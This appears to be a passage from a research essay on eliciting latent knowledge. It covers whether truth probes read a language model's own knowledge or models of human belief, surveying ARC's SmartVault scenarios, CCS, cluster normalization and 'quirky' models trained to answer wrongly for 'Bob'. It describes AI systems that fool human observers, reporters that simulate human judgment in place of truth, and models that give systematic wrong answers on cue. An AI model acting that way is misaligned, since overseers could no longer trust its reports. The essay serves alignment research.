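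The people who were right about continental drift also did not rank above those who were wrong, because they could misjudge a statement that the others got right. Wegener thought the continents moved about 250 centimetres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast. He would have rejected the true statement that the Atlantic widens by less than ten centimetres a year, while an American who thought the ocean didn't widen at all would have accepted it.

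The date may also matter. Historians have often treated a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists as the event that turned the profession against Wegener. If it was, the family needs separate entries for belief in 1925 and belief in 1927. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this history and points out that Americans had discussed drift extensively before the symposium.

Most American geologists in 1925 would have confidently labelled "The continents move" false. The elimination rule needs correct labels, so it would not have applied to their answers.

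More information might not have corrected the labels. According to the National Center for Science Education's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere, so drift solved a problem that hardly any of them were working on. But Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that lack of evidence was not the main obstacle. Later work largely confirmed the evidence that Wegener and the South African geologist Alexander du Toit had gathered. Arthur Holmes had also proposed a mechanism that geologists now generally accept, slow currents in the rock beneath the crust.

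On her account, drift clashed with what American geologists already believed about their science. Their theory of how the crust floats ruled out the squeezing that drift would cause. They also thought that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against one another, whereas Wegener seemed to start from his conclusion. Du Toit's full survey of the evidence, published in 1937, had little effect in North America. Opinion changed in the 1960s, after magnetic surveys of the ocean floor found the parallel stripes that a spreading sea floor should produce.

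The i in B(h, i) must therefore include people's standards for judging evidence as well as the evidence they have seen. Americans in 1925 might have given the same labels even if they had seen more fossils and matching rock formations.

### Three attempts to get better labels

ARC's report on ELK covers three strategies for ruling out the human simulator by improving the labels. Each strategy defeats the current version of the simulator, but Christiano and colleagues then describe a better-informed version that also fits the new labels.

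"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a strategy that begins with a trusted person operating the SmartVault, trying to fool the people watching, and then labeling what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them being used, and concludes that the camera is sound. If observers each check three flaws at random, only 3% of them will check the right one. A reporter that imitates observers will therefore contradict many of the operator's labels, while the direct translator will match them.

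But the observer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it. So a reporter could use only human concepts and still reason more thoroughly than any human, for example by checking all hundred flaws. It would miss the trick only when the predictor had missed it too, and then the direct translator would also be wrong. No reporter can check everything, however, and if the operator encrypts a message, decrypting it may take impossibly long. Christiano and colleagues reply that the direct translator could also fail on such a puzzle, though they leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of hard puzzles might favour the direct translator.

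This thorough reporter fails when a trick depends on something no human knows. One example is an obscure fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

The next strategy is to teach people such facts. AI systems would propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, and the operator would use this knowledge to devise and label tricks. Christiano and colleagues assume that these systems are honest, because they think the strategy fails even then.

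Their objection is that training a network may find useful regularities with less computation than it takes to make people understand them. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the original system, so the research has to stop when this computing budget runs out. A reporter that models what people would understand at that point matches all the labels, so the index of this belief feature includes the budget. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement that followed the report, adds that people could probably understand the remaining facts eventually, with more time or more help.

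The last strategy, *imitative generalization*, tries to give people whatever knowledge training can discover. A computer searches possible changes to people's model of the world for the one that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. For each change, a learned function predicts what people would forecast, with AI help, if they adopted it. People would then adopt the improved model, run the SmartVault with it and label the results. If this works, their labels will defeat a reporter limited to what ordinary research could have found within the budget.

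### Where better labels run out

Imitative generalization can fail because the model that forecasts best may not include diamonds or robbers, a problem Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. The model might describe the vault as atoms in empty space. Their main worry is that it might divide up the world in a way that people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all. People who adopted such a model could forecast the footage very well and still not know how to label "The diamond is in the vault". They might also change what they mean by "diamond" without noticing, and their labels would then no longer answer the original question.

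A false theory of disease shows what a good translation would have to do. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI system knows that a virus does. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If they caught flu from one another, Christiano and colleagues would like the system to answer that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the system should answer that there was none. A human simulator would answer "miasma" both times, because people would blame miasma in both cases. Christiano and colleagues don't count this as a clear test of a method, however, because the human theory is too poor to settle the right answer.

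People might still match their concepts to an unfamiliar model quickly once they had the model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation in which we live. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but perhaps only a few years to find ourselves in it. However, Christiano and colleagues had no procedure for recognising the correct match. A researcher who chooses the translation that fits human labels could still choose one that reports the best available human understanding, because it fits those labels as well.

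The report then moves from improving the labels to training penalties that might favour the direct translator. The contest announcement likewise advises entrants that better data alone probably won't be enough and that the training method will have to depend on the model's internal structure. The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, which changed what the reporter is rewarded for or how much of the predictor it can read, and gives a counterexample to each.

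These are worst cases again, and they don't show that training would produce a better-informed simulator.

### Is fully informed belief simply truth?

The highest-ranking belief feature represents what humanity would believe after inquiry without limit. According to some philosophers, that is what truth is.

In 1878 Charles Peirce defined the true as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". *Truth and Reality* places this definition within his attempt to clarify the idea of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* contrasts it with the view of William James, another founder of pragmatism, that the true is what is expedient in our thinking. Peirce's version is less tied to anyone's present interests. The philosopher Catherine Legg defends it and traces it to mathematics. The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has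 the limit zero, although no term is zero. Similarly, opinion might approach the truth forever without reaching it.

In 1981, Hilary Putnam similarly called truth an idealisation of rational acceptability, so that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions. These conditions can differ from one statement to the next and do not require science to be complete. For "There is a chair in my study", they amount to being in the study with the lights on and nothing wrong with one's eyes. Crispin Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, argues that readers were wrong to be confident that this was Peirce's view.

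If either account is right, a researcher who ended up with the highest-ranking belief feature instead of a truth feature would be no worse off, because the belief feature would not miss any truths.

Realists reply that a statement can be true even if nobody could ever find out. Winston Churchill sneezed some definite number of times in 1945, but the evidence has almost certainly gone. To answer this, a follower of Peirce needs evidence to turn up for every lost fact, which is hard to believe. It isn't enough that evidence for any particular one might turn up. Some of Peirce's interpreters therefore treat eventual agreement as an assumption that investigators can't do without, rather than as a claim they could support with evidence.

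ARC's contest announcement includes tampering with the SmartVault that no later action can reveal, because the thief has disconnected the camera and controls from the world and connected them to a convincing simulation. Everyone who investigates through the camera and controls will agree that the diamond is safe. Taken literally, Peirce's definition seems to make this agreement the truth, even though the diamond is gone and the predictor's forecast included the theft.

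A defender of Peirce can say that these people are cut off from the evidence and so aren't really investigating the vault. Putnam could say that the ideal conditions for this question include standing in the actual vault. Both replies seem right, but they save the definition by counting conditions as ideal only when nothing in them misleads the investigator. Identifying those conditions is hard without relying on a prior idea of what is true, so the realist has the stronger argument here.

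Little of this affects the choice of a probe, because a model has no record of what ideal investigators concluded. To estimate whether they would call a program secure, it would mostly have to work out whether the program is secure. Its estimate of ideal belief should therefore stay close to T except where evidence is lost or hidden. Labels come from people who know far less than ideal investigators. Neither Peirce nor Putnam gives any reason to equate such people's beliefs with the truth, and American geologists in 1925 were wrong even by Peirce's definition.

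### What a smaller gap is worth

Suppose the researcher never rules out the last belief feature and reads it by mistake. Her probe will then be wrong only where the people whose beliefs the feature represents would be wrong. A probe as accurate as GPQA's skilled non-experts would get about 66% of the questions wrong, while one as accurate as the experts would get 35% wrong. Using labels that rule out non-expert belief would therefore remove nearly half of the errors.

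Labelers could also learn something new from a high-ranking belief feature. The thorough reporter in ARC's first strategy uses no facts about the camera that people couldn't understand, but it checks all hundred flaws where an observer checks three. Its answers are what the observers would conclude if they had thought of everything relevant, which would be valuable to a security team.

Better labels may leave T as the only feature in a particular network that fits them, since a probe can only read what the network already represents. Laypeople and experts wrote much of the text that language models learn from, but nobody has written from the standpoint of humanity after centuries more research. Representing the best-informed beliefs is therefore less useful for predicting text. If the only human beliefs a network represents are those of laypeople and ordinary experts, labels from AI-assisted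 experts could rule out both.

But the researcher couldn't easily confirm that this had happened. A network might work out what AI-assisted experts would believe only when a question requires it, and future training text will include more of what such experts write. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* also raises the possibility that a predictor encodes what people think in a form that is easier to translate than its full model of the world.

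The benefit is smaller when an AI system searches for plans that people will approve of, as the SmartVault does. Suppose only one plan in a million would fool AI-assisted experts. A search through ten million plans would find about ten of these, and the system might choose one that looked better than the other plans. If better-informed judges made such plans ten times rarer, a search ten times as large would find just as many.

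## Do language models represent human beliefs separately from truth?

T and B can fit trusted labels equally well only if the network contains both. If it contains T but no belief feature that matches the labels, no belief feature fits them as well as T does. If it contains such a belief feature but no T, no probe can read T, and better labels only lead to a better-informed B. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on which of these features networks represent.

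Experiments have shown that language models can work out what a particular character in a story believes. A network could do this without having a feature for informed human belief (B) that it computes for any statement, even when the text mentions nobody's opinion. If a network did have such a feature, it might be the same as T. Nobody seems to have shown that networks have this feature, or that it differs from T.

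### A few viewpoints or hundreds?

Burns expected a network to keep only a few truth-like features, because most individual viewpoints rarely help it predict text. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues expected more of these features, because internet text is full of groups and characters with their own beliefs, and a model that tracks those beliefs will predict the text better. In a critique of CCS, Robert Huben argued that language models' skill at role-play suggests they capture much of the variety in human opinion. He imagined hundreds of truth-like features that disagree in complicated and overlapping ways, including one for the views of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist.

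Picking one candidate out of 500 takes about nine bits, fewer than the ten that Burns was prepared to accept, so the dispute over the number of bits is small. Whether the researcher has any way to supply those bits matters more. Trusted labels rule out every viewpoint that gets a checkable question wrong. But superhuman versions of rival political outlooks could get all those questions right and disagree only on questions nobody can settle, so labels would rule out none of them.

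Skill at role-play also doesn't show that a network keeps a feature for every role, since it could compute a viewpoint only when the text calls for it. The best evidence on this comes from studies of how models track the beliefs of characters in short stories.

### What a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories in which a character may or may not see a change. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. They then fitted probes to predict from these activations whether the statement was true in the story and whether Noor believed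 it.

They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

To test whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues pushed its activations along the direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while pushing in random directions left it at 33%. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The push may have made DeepSeek-7B more likely to report a false belief without making it better at detecting when Noor had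 one.

Later work supports the basic finding. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues added control tasks to check that such probes weren't exploiting accidental patterns. They found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better.

Zhu and colleagues treat the facts of the story as the model's own belief. But anyone who had read the whole story would believe the same facts, so their probe for these facts could be detecting either T or a B for a well-informed reader. The experiment separates the facts from the belief of someone who missed something, such as Noor. In the previous section's terms, her information index is too low for her beliefs to match a reader's labels.

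### How models find the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation in larger models, including Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and Carla then fills another with coffee. Neither knows what the other did. The model has to predict what Carla believes her container holds.

The network tags each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and stores the character and container tags alongside the drink. To answer the question, it uses the tags for Carla and her container to find the matching drink, then retrieves the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. If the story says that Carla can see Bob, another lookback fetches information about what Bob did.

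They tested this account by copying activations between stories. They wrote a second story with different drinks and the characters and containers in reverse order, so that the answer was the first drink, tea. When they copied activations from the middle layers at the end of this story into the original run, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer was the first drink in the original story but the answer to neither question, so the copied activations had carried something like "first drink". Copying activations from later layers, which carried the word itself, changed the answer to "tea".

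In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models keep belief and reality apart. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A small part of the activations, called a slot, holds the colour. Changing the slot changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so the slot doesn't mark a colour as believed or real. Other activations, present when the question arrives, select which of the two to report. Swapping these switched the answer between Anna's belief and reality without bringing in colours from another story. The pattern held in three model families at about seven billion parameters.

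According to Steele and colleagues, the network rereads the value from the text when a question calls for it, instead of keeping it in a dedicated store. If so, both sides of the dispute over numbers could be partly right, because a network could reproduce hundreds of viewpoints, as Huben expected, while keeping few of them as standing features, as Burns expected. Researchers usually fit truth probes to bare statements such as "Cats are mammals", which mention no character whose beliefs the network could look up. When Steele and colleagues ended a prompt with the bare words "The cup is", models completed it with the real colour.

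But these stories contain everything the network needs to know, such as the colour of Anna's cup, which it couldn't have learned in training. The experiments don't show how a network represents what biologists think about cats. It has to learn that from millions of documents and may store it quite differently.

### When facts and stated beliefs conflict

Models sometimes confuse what a person has said they believe with what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Belief in the Machine* with a benchmark called KaBLE. They collected 500 true sentences from ten subject areas and altered each slightly to make a false one. They then put all 1,000 sentences into 13 question templates, which gave 13,000 questions.

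One template reads "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?", and the correct answer is always yes. When *p* was false, 15 models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generations and earlier averaged only 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% when the believer was "James" or "Mary". *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, the version published in November 2025, covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

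These results are better evidence of how models answer than of what they represent. The prompt states the belief, so a model only has to repeat it, and a missing concept of belief does not easily explain the gap between "I" and "James". James Zou, who co-led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If a user says they believe that people use only 10% of their brains and asks the model what the user believes, the model explains that this is a myth. Developers train assistants to correct misconceptions, so the models may correct the user instead of answering the question.

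Newer models do better on many related tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, reports that frontier models match people on many tests of reasoning about others' mental states. However, simple changes to the tests still cause them to make mistakes, and a model that correctly predicts what someone believes doesn't always act accordingly. Steele and colleagues found that models with seven billion parameters could reliably infer a character's belief from what the character saw, but models with three billion could not. Across the 41 open models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), larger models also tend to be more sensitive to what characters know.

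However, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that confusion between fact and belief is still widespread across the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. A model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, or "New Jersey", the true location, when asked where James believes it is.

Wang and colleagues used a system of AI agents to design and run experiments on the cause. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, they found one attention head that mattered most for reporting the stated belief. Switching it off cut accuracy on questions about the belief from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on questions about the fact stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on questions about the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about the belief to 100%.

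Different parts of the network therefore help to report the fact and the stated belief. The perfect score also suggests that the network may have answered the belief questions by simply copying the city in the prompt, since nothing was bringing back the remembered fact. In either case, informed people know the "fact", so the heads that restore it could be restoring either T or B.

### Truth as what reliable people say

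The experiments discussed so far concern beliefs that the text describes. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, studied something closer to a standing B. They started from Jacob Andreas's proposal that a language model infers who is writing. No author is right about everything, but reliable authors may share other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group them into a "truthful persona" and predict what someone of that kind would write.

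Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, a small chat model from 2023, questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. A probe that read only Alpaca's activations on the question could predict whether the answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, which is better than random guessing. Alpaca had not yet produced an answer, so the probe can't have detected whether the answer was true. It may have picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

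They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. On unrelated questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to people. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10% or less. Since the training facts didn't help answer the new questions, the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had changed which persona the model adopted. The evidence is weaker on a separate set of misconceptions, where the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers still reduced it to 31%.

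The researchers trained small transformers on invented arithmetic to control what the models learned. Each operator had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition, applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5, but some authors in the training data treated it as subtraction and wrote 1. When some authors were reliable across all operators, the network could extend an author's habits to an operator it had never seen that author use. When each author was right about different operators, the network generalised erratically.

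When the data included both reliable and unreliable authors, the network's activations contained both the true and the false answer just before it produced one. For both kinds of author, probes recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, compared with about 46% and 25% for the controls. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the author.

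This is good evidence that a network can represent what two groups would say about the same question. But the researchers chose at random which meaning of an operator was true, so the network could learn "truth" only as the practice of a certain group. Joshi and colleagues similarly define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on. By that definition, the truthful persona is closer to B than to T. They add that, if their hypothesis is right, a model couldn't extend truthfulness to contexts where its training data contained no true statements. If personas fully explained truth probes, a network might have a feature for what reliable people believe and no T.

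Joshi and colleagues don't claim that groups of authors are the whole explanation. They say they don't know which features the model uses to group authors, or whether those features have much to do with truth. Their probe also worked better on some topics than others, which may mean that there are several smaller groups of reliable authors instead of one. B would then be harder to find as a single feature, though a probe could still combine the groups, as the pooled labels of geologists and cardiologists did in the previous section.

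### Would a network represent what nobody knows?

Burns argued that a superhuman model, GPT-n, would need a truth feature to continue a series of correct answers to questions no human can answer. He compared the feature to sentiment, which language models represent because the mood of a text helps predict the next words.

To predict correctly, GPT-n has to infer that the source is reliable, which is a property of the speaker. It might infer this from a formal style, as in the persona account, so correct prediction may not require representing truth. But if the answers are the only clue, the network has to compare them with its own estimates, which are what T represents. So the argument supports a T that the network computes while reading such a series of answers. For other text, Burns suggested prompting or training GPT-n to take seriously the possibility of a truthful superhuman author.

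Burns also worried that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to language, and gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing system whose concepts have no link to words. Wang and colleagues describe another case, Evo2, a model trained on DNA sequences that has an internal feature for alpha helices, the spiral structures in many proteins. Activating this feature raised the average predicted helix content of the proteins encoded by Evo2's generated sequences from 43.8% to 56.6%. Evo2 therefore represents something about proteins, but its input is DNA, not sentences such as "This protein is mostly helix", and it has no feature for whether such a sentence is true.

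A language model processes such sentences, but it could keep some of its knowledge in a form that it never applies to them. One commenter on Burns's proposal agreed that GPT-n would continue the series correctly but was less sure that truth would be easy to extract from the network. The network might combine its knowledge only while predicting the next word, and a probe simple enough to learn from a few labels might then detect nothing. The commenter still thought it more likely than not that extracting truth would be simpler than the full next-word calculation, at least for some time after models passed human level.

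The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have raised a more basic doubt about when an internal state counts as a belief. Steele and colleagues credit them with four criteria: the state should be accurate, be coherent, work the same way across topics, and be used by the model. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that coherence, which is what CCS mainly tests for, is a fragile test on its own.

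These criteria set a reasonable standard for T, and a probe that reads sentence length or political leaning would probably fail them. But a feature for informed human belief could meet all four. It would be accurate wherever people can check, roughly as coherent as informed people are, and available on every topic they write about, and the network would use it constantly to predict what they write. Meeting the criteria can therefore show that a network represents something like a belief about a statement, but not whose belief it is.

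### One feature or two?

A network may also have a single feature that serves as both T and B. If a model has no more knowledge than the experts whose work it was trained on, its best estimate of whether a claim is true may just be its estimate of what they think. Burns guessed in 2022 that models of the time were in roughly this position. There would then be no reason for separate features for truth and expert belief to form until the model began reaching conclusions that experts did not share.

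None of the experiments above covers that case. Anna, James, Noor and the unreliable authors in Joshi's arithmetic are all wrong about things the researchers know. The probe for the beliefs of an earlier era, mentioned at the start, also separates truth from the views of people we can now correct. To show that T and informed belief are two features, researchers would need to find statements on which the network's conclusion differs from what well-informed people believe, and then find both answers in its activations.

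## Which feature do probes find in experiments?

Most experiments on probes have tested whether they find truth or some feature simpler than informed human belief, such as a random word in the prompt or a character's opinion. Methods that use no labels often find the simpler feature. Probes fitted to correct labels usually find truth, even when the model's own answer is wrong. But correct labels can only rule out features that sometimes disagree with them, such as a random word or the opinion of a character who is often mistaken, and so they can't rule out a model of informed human belief.

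### The CCS loss

CCS, Burns and colleagues' label-free search, fits a probe to the activations for each question followed by "Yes" and by "No". The probe gives each version a value between 0 and 1, p(Yes) and p(No), which CCS treats as the probability that the version is true. CCS then adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the following loss, summed over all questions:

[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

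The first term measures consistency and grows as the sum of the two probabilities moves away from 1. The second term measures confidence. Without it, a probe could be perfectly consistent by giving every version a probability of 0.5.

If a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a value of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a value of 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. A probe that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives both 0.9 has a loss of 1.45. To classify a question, CCS averages p(Yes) and 1 − p(No) and labels it "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

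An irrelevant feature, whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", fits this loss perfectly. To remove it, CCS normalises the "Yes" and "No" versions separately before fitting the probe. It subtracts each group's average activations from the activations in that group, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

### Any yes/no feature can minimise the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss is not specific to truth. Take any yes/no feature of a question, for instance whether it contains an even number of letters, and let h be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now consider a probe with p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h. Its consistency term is

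[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0.

One of this probe's two values is always 0, so its confidence term is 0 as well, and no probe can have a lower loss. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe answers "yes", as a truth probe would. It also wrongly answers "yes" to "Are cats birds?", which has 12 letters, and its loss is still zero.

Their other theorem applies to any probe, whatever its loss. Replacing each of the probe's two values for a question with 1 minus that value reverses its answer, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term stays at 0.01. The confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 under the original formula, which gives a lower loss for values near 0 but not for values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by using the smallest of p(Yes), p(No), 1 − p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), which is 0.1 both before and after the change. Reversing the answers to chosen questions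 can therefore produce any pattern of answers without changing the corrected loss.

T and B are both features of this kind. If each gives a firm yes or no to every question, a probe for either has zero CCS loss, even on questions that people cannot answer. Unlike training on human labels, CCS can use those questions, but they don't help it distinguish T from B unless one feature is less confident than the other. A later section covers that case.

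The theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. CCS searches among linear probes, and a network may have no direction that represents the number of letters in a question. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which features CCS finds in practice.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by a claim that its sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. They fitted 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights. They also tried two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters.

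All three methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the words were included. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a review followed by her opinion of whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers chose her opinion at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. An older model, T5-11B, gave similar results. In a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was weaker and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

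In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly unless the topic was a company. She refused to give that answer because she disliked capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and the rest gave the right topic. The probes did well on other topics, so they hadn't failed at the task in general. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic on all the texts, and the instruction-tuned T5 showed no effect.

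This experiment is the closest of the three to a test of belief, because the probe's answer matched an opinion that Alice had not yet stated. But the prompt ended with "Alice says" followed by one of the options. If Alice avoids the word "company", then "Alice says" followed by the wrong topic is a true sentence. The probe could have been tracking the truth of that whole sentence, so the result doesn't clearly show that CCS tracked a character's belief rather than the truth.

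### Why the prominent feature wins

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why CCS tends to find whatever feature varies most. Let X and Y be the totals along some direction for the two versions of a question. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the totals lie far from zero, which the confidence term of the CCS loss also favours. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which the consistency term favours. A direction along which the two versions differ strongly will therefore tend to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

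PCA finds only the direction of greatest variance. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original CCS results that PCA was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. CCS's consistency requirement therefore seems to add little.

The random words are still puzzling, because "Banana" ends both versions of a question and so can't make them differ. Laurito and colleagues suggest that networks also represent combinations of features. Suppose the network has a match feature, which is +1 when "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise. The table uses invented values to compare this feature with one for whether the claim about the review is true.

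| Review | Last word | Match feature ("positive" version, "negative" version) | Truth feature ("positive" version, "negative" version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Unfavourable | Banana | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Favourable | Shed | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Unfavourable | Shed | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

Both features take opposite values on the two versions of every review and average zero over all the "positive" versions, so the usual normalisation removes neither. A probe for the match feature has a low loss and perfectly predicts which word ends the prompt.

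The results with stated opinions could have a similar explanation. If Alice says a review is positive, the claim "I think it is positive" repeats her word, while "I think it is negative" does not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their probe may detect only whether the two words match. They say they do not know whether it tracks Alice's beliefs, because both explanations fit their results equally well.

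### Cluster normalization

The table also suggests a way to remove the match feature. Among the "Banana" reviews, this feature is +1 for every "positive" version, so subtracting the group's average reduces it to zero. The truth feature already averages zero in that group, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. Laurito and colleagues' method, cluster normalization, therefore sorts the questions into groups and normalizes each group separately.

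The method must find the groups without labels and without sorting the questions by their answers. It averages the activations of the two versions of each question and clusters the averages. A feature that takes opposite values on the two versions cancels out of the average, so the clustering can't use it. The word "Banana" appears in both versions, so its effect on the activations remains in the average.

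When the prompts contained random words, cluster normalization raised accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA. When they contained Alice's stated opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%. Laurito and colleagues also tried five other small models and generally saw improvements, though Phi-2 did worse with the method when the prompt contained Alice's opinion.

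Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about Alice's implied opinion. When the examples showed Alice avoiding the word "company", Mistral's own accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%, but no CCS probe consistently gave Alice's answer. Most probes identified the correct topic. Laurito and colleagues suspect that model size explains the difference, since Mistral-7B is a tenth as large as Chinchilla and may represent Alice's attitude less prominently. If they are right, label-free methods could find more beliefs by mistake in larger models.

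Cluster normalization would not remove B. Like T, B takes opposite values on a claim and its negation, so it cancels out when the two are averaged and can't affect the clustering. Laurito and colleagues say that the method does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

One experiment tested prompt wording that Farquhar and colleagues had introduced. Mistral was given true and false claims, many of which played on common misconceptions. Adding instructions to take each claim literally and avoid popular myths raised the accuracy of PCA from 66% to 79%, with or without clustering. Attributing the answers to a careful Professor Smith gave the same result. A probe trained with labels reached 81% under every prompt, so the information was apparently about as readable each time, but the wording changed which feature the label-free methods found. A researcher who didn't know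 the answers would have no principled way to choose the wording.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

If label-free methods find the most prominent feature, probes trained with labels on easy questions may do better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this on models that can give the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob".

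Bob's mistakes follow rules. When checking addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 2,341 + 58 = 2,399 and accepts 2,341 + 58 = 3,399. He judges a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Each task has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number being added. Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of the examples "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

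In the main test, the researchers fitted probes to correct labels on Alice's easy examples and then applied them to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions, and the model is truthful only on those. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

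They converted the scores into a recovered share, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues did for their weak supervisors. The floor was the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, which averaged 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard examples, so it recovered

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53),

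or about 75% of the gap. When the researchers used examples of all difficulties, the best method recovered 89%. Much of what the models had computed about the right answer remained readable while they gave Bob's wrong one. Probes fitted to Bob's answers likewise didn't switch to Alice's answers when her name appeared, which suggests that the networks computed both answers whichever name was in the prompt.

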